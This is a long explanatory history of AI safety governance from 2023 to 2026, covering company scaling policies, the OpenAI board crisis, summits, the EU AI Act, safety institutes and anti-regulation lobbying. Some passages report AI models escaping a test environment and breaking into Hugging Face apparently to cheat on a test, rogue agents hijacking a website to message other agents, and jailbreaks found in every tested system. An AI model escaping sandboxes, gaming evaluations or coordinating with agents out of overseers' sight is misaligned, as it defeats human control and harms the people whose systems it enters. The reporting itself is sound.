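| Main dangers | Misuse, especially biological weapons; self-replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
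| Tests after a rise in effective compute of | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| If safeguards are missing | Pause training or delay release | No release if risk stays above "medium"; no further development if it stays "critical" | Pause, or add other precautions such as more precise tests |

OpenAI tested most often, but allowed itself to keep developing a model it rated "high" risk as long as it did not release the model. Google DeepMind made the loosest promise, because it could respond to a missing safeguard with a measure short of a pause. Anthropic (2026) later took some credit for both frameworks, saying that its rivals had followed "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months.

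Four days after Google DeepMind's publication, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Samsung, Musk's xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the industry had now made, at least on paper, a promise that one safety-minded company had made eight months earlier.

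Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and each chose its own thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such frameworks. At least four of the 16 original signatories had therefore not published one, which was the easiest part of the promise to keep.

Companies also decided which harms their safety frameworks covered. *Whose Safety?* points out that they designed the frameworks internally, without public consultation, and that most have no threshold for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black job applicants would not trigger any safeguards. The two exceptions the paper names are Nvidia, whose framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and the Canadian company Cohere.

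### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A company that judges its own tests needs someone inside it with the power to say no. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the board of directors reverse management's decisions on safety. But a month before OpenAI published the framework, the board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days.

OpenAI's founders had designed its board to resist commercial pressure. The board belonged to the original nonprofit, controlled the profit-making arm, and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had no seat on it, despite committing about $13 billion to the company. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They gave no examples to the staff or the public.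 The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept a seat.

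People who were there disagree about whether safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal, though the episode is usually described as a victory for commercial interests over safety. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for three days before Altman's return, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the company hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, that he had written the other directors a 52-page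 memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product is in dispute. It is still unclear whether Altman misled them, which he has denied, and how far the directors' own views about AI risk made them readier to act.

Either way, the board's legal power had little effect without the support of the staff and the company that supplied its computers. The episode is weaker evidence that no safety-minded board could win such a fight, because this one never made a public case about safety. A board that could show employees a dangerous test result might do better.

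In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superintelligence. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had meanwhile begun to loosen its own policy. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But as Williams and Freund note, a footnote now let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 exception had covered a rogue state rather than ordinary competition. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. In March 2025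 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that stolen weights were unlikely to lead to this. That may well be right, but the timing was awkward because the company had to meet the standard days later.

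On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy altogether and dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company also could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

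Anthropic also found that the thresholds were much vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Some of the safeguards it had planned for higher levels might be impossible for a single company. A RAND study described the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible". The company had also hoped that governments would act once they saw dangerous abilities appear, but the US government had not done so.

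Another reason, according to Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards, adds public safety goals that the company describes as non-binding, and requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one also have good safeguards and that it has fallen behind them. Neither condition is likely to hold often while the race is as close as it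 is now. An update in April added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to anything more.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not. He later wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some presumably chose where to work because of those promises. The 2024 footnote is only a partial defence, since Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that its pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

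On balance, they still prefer the new policy to a promise to pause that they doubt Anthropic would have kept. They value the risk reports, especially for models used only inside the company. Their strongest criticism is that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should be pressing harder for strong regulation. They also worry that other companies will loosen their policies without adopting the new reports.

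Anthropic's argument about competitors is sound but incomplete, because it had competitors in 2023 too. Since then, the next safeguards had become more burdensome, and governments had become less likely to make everyone else adopt them. The company also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen when it gave up the pledge.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

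In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would let them cheat on an internal test. A month later OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, the state AI safety law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security throughout.

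On 9 September OpenAI went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and incident reports, along with shared measures of how close AI systems were to improving themselves without human help. He also said governments should agree on when development must slow or stop. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had set out a plan for a federal framework, but Lehane's appeal was clearly more urgent.

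Lehane also said that the duties should fall only on the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and that Congress should not use them to restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted. This was a large change. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* noted that the company had previously sided with the Trump administration against separate state rules.

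To show good faith, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, including some it had earlier declined to support. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, or the day before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. For those two bills at least, the endorsement could hardly have affected the outcome.

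### Conviction, advantage and fear of harsher law

A company might adopt safety language because its leaders believe it, because it hurts rivals, or because a mild rule now could prevent a severe one later. The language is consistent with all three motives, so the useful evidence is what companies did when safety conflicted with their business interests.

Anthropic's record is the best evidence that companies adopted safety policies out of conviction. No law required such a policy in September 2023, and a promise to stop training was an unusual thing for a young company to offer its investors. In 2025 it applied stricter safeguards without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold for them. But Anthropic describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, and it withdrew its pledge to stop training when the next ones looked ruinous. Its leaders seem to believe that the danger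 is real and that the company must stay at the front, and they acted on the second belief when the two conflicted.

Both companies stopped some work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, and said, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported training pauses at both companies. Some in the industry attributed these to an open letter, endorsed by both companies, that asked government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI if necessary. These measures set the companies back, and no law required them. But the companies' models had already broken into other people's systems, and carrying on as before would have hurt the companies too. A commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher suggested that next time they pause work "before there's any absurd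 loss of control events".

The argument that regulation would give OpenAI a competitive advantage rests mainly on who can afford to comply. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could form a "moat" around OpenAI by raising costs for newer developers. OpenAI made the same argument against state rules in 2025, writing to Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and OpenAI wants federal duties to spare start-ups as well, so the moat would appear only if legislators later extended the rules to smaller firms. An advantage over rivals of similar size is more plausible. The Next Web observed that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so a law would cost such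 a company little and would oblige any less careful rival to catch up, which a company with sincere fears would also want.

Fear of harsher law explains OpenAI's timing better than either of the other explanations. The company opposed a stricter California bill in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a super PAC hostile to strict state AI laws. It asked for binding rules only after the Hugging Face attack, when members of Congress were already discussing their own. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike uncertainty about regulation. Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities changed the company's mind. That could be true, but supporters of the earlier bills had been telling OpenAI for two years roughly what it learned in July.

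One of Lehane's requests is that developers give prompt written notice to anyone whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. This would burden OpenAI more than most companies. According to The Business Times, rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet.

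## Governments from the Bletchley summit to New Delhi

In 2023 the leading companies were publishing safety policies that hardly any government had the staff to check. Ministers responded by founding state bodies to test the strongest models and by meeting at summits to agree on what the dangers were. Catastrophic risk was the main subject of the first summit but was left out of the final text of the fourth.

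| Summit | Main text | Who endorsed it | Who did not | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No country present | Main concern |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China | One theme of several, with specific examples |
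| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US and UK | Absent; one short passage on "trust and safety" |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | No major AI power | Absent |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which included a version of the worry Bostrom had raised nine years earlier in *Superintelligence*.

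The governments made modest promises. They would study the risks together, write policies to address them that could differ by country, and consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. As with the one-sentence statement on extinction five months earlier, agreeing on the danger was easier than agreeing on what anyone had to do about it.

In Seoul the subject widened to "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), national leaders signed a general declaration on the first day and ministers from a larger group signed their own statement on the second. The ministers were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley, saying that a model could pose severe risks if it gave real help to people trying to make chemical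 or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to propose thresholds for such risks in time for the Paris summit. China took part in the ministers' session but is not among the signatories listed in The World and Japan Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies made the safety commitments described in the previous section, and governments agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported.

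### Biden's executive order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It placed duties on companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, less than a third of the computing used to train GPT-3. The reasoning was that a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen if trained on the right data.

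The order gave officials no power to block a release, whatever the tests showed. Much of it dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI, which had little to do with catastrophe. Republicans objected to these parts and to the burden on developers, and their 2024 election platform promised to repeal the order. Some critics doubted that Congress had meant a Cold War law on industrial production to cover reports on software.

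Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to identify and then suspend or undo any measures taken under it that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalised a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers. Developers' duty to share their safety test results with the government had lasted less than fifteen months. The companies' voluntary agreements to let government scientists test their models survived, but the government lost its right to insist on seeing the results of the companies' own tests.

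### Vance in Paris

Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance went to Paris for the third summit, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. Macron wanted to attract investment and show that Europe could compete. The summit's statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risk they specifically promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul. Catastrophic risk had therefore already been dropped from the text that the new American government refused to sign, so Vance's speech cannot explain the omission.

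He told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. People remembered his line, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, and criticised European rules on privacy and online content for the costs they imposed on American firms. He also told governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might protect the company instead of the public, a problem known as regulatory capture.

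*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomed the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that a developer should show that something is safe before the public is exposed to it. This fairly summarises Vance's view of regulation, but he did not dismiss every danger. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* transcribes a passage in which he promised to stop hostile governments from using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military advantage, and to safeguard American AI. He treated the danger as coming mainly from other countries, and said little about harm that an American model might cause by accident.

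His suspicion of large companies is reasonable, but a rule that helps established companies may still be needed to prevent a disaster. The rest of the speech does not address the argument made at Bletchley that developers do not fully understand what their models can do. Building faster does not help with that unless every serious problem shows up early and in a form that people can fix.

Britain did not sign either. Its government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. On the second point at least, it wanted a stronger text, although its refusal to sign made the two countries appear to have taken the same position.

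### New Delhi

No government needed to refuse the fourth summit's declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran among its endorsers. Its seven themes include cheaper access to computing, AI in science, job training and energy efficiency. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". On security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and said that understanding the subject better remained important.

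India and many of the other participants had their own reasons for this, beyond any pressure from the Trump administration, which would hardly have signed the Bletchley text. They have no frontier companies to regulate, and they fear being left out of the technology at least as much as they fear losing control of it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes hopes that the meeting would help "middle powers" keep the benefits from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. It also reports that the week produced few binding commitments, so little came of those hopes beyond investment announcements.

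### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union had meanwhile passed a binding law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document how it works, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Exemptions apply to some open models.

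The Act sets much stricter duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. These developers must notify the European Commission and test their models, including by attacking them. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

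An accompanying code of practice explains how developers can comply and lists four risks they must consider in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI accepted only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Loss of control was therefore part of most leading American developers' compliance work a few months after the Paris summit's statement had omitted it.

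The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) noted that the EU was already considering postponing parts of the Act and had withdrawn a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. They saw this as part of a wider turn from safety towards competition.

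Much of the pressure for delay was European. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the rules for general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause too, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for one on the high-risk rules. American technology companies also lobbied for delay, and the Trump administration attacked European technology rules in general. Supporters of a delay had one good practical argument. The bodies writing the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing in detail how.

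The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The final law took effect in July 2026 and moved the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and those for products to August 2028. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so people worried about discriminatory hiring software lost more from it than people worried about catastrophe.

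### The institutes under new names

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the American institute's original aims as assessing AI risks, publishing safety benchmarks and bringing interested groups together. Neither institute could give companies orders, and both relied on voluntary agreements to test models, often before release.

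Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after Vance's speech. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Most of its work continued, including research on whether people could lose control of AI systems, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

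The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, summarises two years of the institute's tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. The time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

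The American renaming went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The second claim was odd, since the institute's standards had been voluntary. The new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The list of risks does not mention loss of control, although the wording allows for it.

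Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argued that the United States was moving from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours safeguards, was less concerned. In a statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, it welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

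For about a year the second view looked mostly right. In May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed so that its scientists could see what the models could do. These tests suggest that the government was still interested in dangerous capabilities.

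The centre has lost independence and influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. In June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre seems to have tested the technology days before officials restricted access to two Anthropic models, but its findings apparently mattered less than the opinions of people close to the president.

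By November the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it still had no permanent head. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or suppress inconvenient findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

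It has little money. The Associated Press gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts the British budget at nearly six times the American one, because it counts half of a two-year loan towards the American total. It also notes that the companies' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That may understate the American work, some of which can take place in classified settings, out of public view.

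Britain's institute has a different weakness in that most of the companies it tests are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1. By 12 October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about this, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

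The international network of institutes that governments had agreed on in Seoul followed the same pattern. It began work in November 2024 and a year later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that members, including the United States, promised to redouble their work on measuring and evaluating AI.

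The claim that governments abandoned safety after 2024 is therefore true of the summit texts and the American reporting duty, but not of testing, which increased. Its defenders could still reply that a test prevents nothing unless somebody has to act on it. In both countries developers can legally ignore the findings, and since June 2026 the American public has not been able to read them.

### Britain without a frontier AI bill

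Britain has the best-funded testing body in the world but still no law requiring developers to heed it. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted that pledge back at the government more than a year after it took office. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was already weaker. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, ministers would only "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". People expected a draft by the end of that year, but none came. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill either, as Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted.

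LabourList's article cites competing priorities as the reason. Another likely reason is that a British law would mainly affect American companies, whose cooperation the institute needs and whose investment the government wants.

Individual members of Parliament have tried to go further. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to do serious damage to British security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to progress much, because such bills rarely pass without government support.

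After the AI break-ins of summer 2026, ministers became more willing to legislate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, covering "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the plans contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not on the company whose model caused it.

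On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's scientists as writing that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also thought, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

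In response, Burnham proposed another international agreement. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain leads in 2027, to agree that people will keep control of AI systems and that independent experts will check developers' work. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls this a "Manchester Compact". The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

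## The case against safety regulation and the people who organised it

Twenty months before JD Vance warned in Paris about large companies that ask for safety rules, the investor Marc Andreessen made the same argument in an essay that drew together most of the objections to regulating AI. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), then built a political operation around those objections. The ideas had begun to circulate among a few people on Twitter a year before the essay.

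### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that plays on effective altruism. Several users replied asking what e/acc was, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account in The New Atlantis. The movement's followers believe that faster AI development is best for humanity and that attempts to slow it do harm. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

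The founders set out their reasoning that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starting from physics. They wrote that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up energy, and that living and intelligent things are especially good at this, so the universe favours futures with more intelligence. They proposed to follow this "will of the universe" and cared little whether the intelligence was human.

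They argue for free markets using the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the more fitness varies within a population, the faster its average fitness improves. Suppose two equally large groups of firms grow at 0% and 10% a year. Average growth starts at 5% and rises as the faster group makes up more of the total, at first by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. If every firm grew at 5%, the average would never change. They conclude that a regulator who makes all developers work in the same way removes the variety that drives progress. They add that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic economy, and that central control fails badly if the people at the top are corrupt.

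The physics does not support the conclusion, because the fact that nature tends toward an outcome is not a reason to help bring it about. A reader commenting on the post compared this reasoning to a doctor refusing to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The argument about markets is better, but competition improves a population by letting bad variants fail while the others survive. It does not protect against a single failure that destroys the whole population, which is what people who fear superintelligence have in mind.

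E/acc was small and partly a joke, but some powerful people liked it. In 2023 Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. The movement also popularised the words "doomer" and "decel" (short for decelerationist) for people who wanted to slow AI development.

### Andreessen's two essays of 2023

Andreessen helped write one of the first popular web browsers and became one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors. A week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published a 7,000-word reply to the general alarm about AI. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

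In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) promised every child an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. He divided the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that supported Prohibition in 1920s America. The Baptists believed that alcohol was ruining the country, while the bootleggers wanted to sell it illegally. In his telling, today's Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if new rules kept competitors out. He added that anyone paid a salary or given grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

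He accepted one danger, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use AI. He argued that existing laws forbid what they would do with it, and that governments should use AI to defend against them. Otherwise, he thought companies should build AI as fast as they could and open models should face no regulatory barriers.

In October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which was angrier. He wrote that slowing AI "will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", as Jones (2023) reported in Fortune. The enemies he named included "existential risk", according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), and "tech ethics", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). His list therefore covered both safety and ethics researchers, who had spent the year quarrelling over the open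 letters.

The literary critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's first essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when discussing its benefits, but as mere code, no more alive than a toaster, when discussing its dangers. He also objected that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except those of an investor who would get richer if AI succeeded.

### "Little Tech" and the endorsement of Trump

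In December 2023 Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would start donating to politicians who shared its optimism about technology. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) reports that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees by the following July. Most of this went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democratic members of Congress.

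On 5 July 2024 the two founders published their programme, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), using "Little Tech" to mean technology start-ups as opposed to large established companies. They argued that big companies "wire the government" against small ones, and that start-ups lose these fights because they have no presence in Washington. They said the firm would support politicians who supported Little Tech and oppose those who opposed it, whatever their party or other views.

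AI took up only a small part of the founders' list of complaints. They wrote at greater length about the treatment of blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop start-ups, obstacles to selling start-ups to larger firms, and a proposed tax on gains that investors had not yet cashed in. They said the tax would "absolutely kill" venture capital.

Eleven days later, in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates on cryptocurrency, AI and tax, and endorsed Trump. His party had just promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. But the tax and the cryptocurrency rules threatened their business more directly, so their move to the Republicans can't be attributed to AI safety. Horowitz also announced in October that he would donate in support of Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. The firm's influence on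 AI policy nevertheless grew after Trump won, and Sriram Krishnan, one of its partners, became a White House adviser on AI.

The Little Tech label hides some of the firm's interests. Andreessen has sat on the board of Meta since 2008, and the firm invests in frontier AI developers. In 2024 the firm campaigned against SB 1047, a California safety bill whose main duties would have fallen on companies much larger than a typical start-up.

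### The trade associations and policy groups

Like investors, the largest technology companies organised against regulation. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. It has fought individual state bills and supports federal preemption of state AI laws. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's biggest business lobby, also supports preemption and is funded mainly by its member companies. S&P Global (2025) listed the Chamber alongside Trump and Senator Ted Cruz as backers of a moratorium on state rules.

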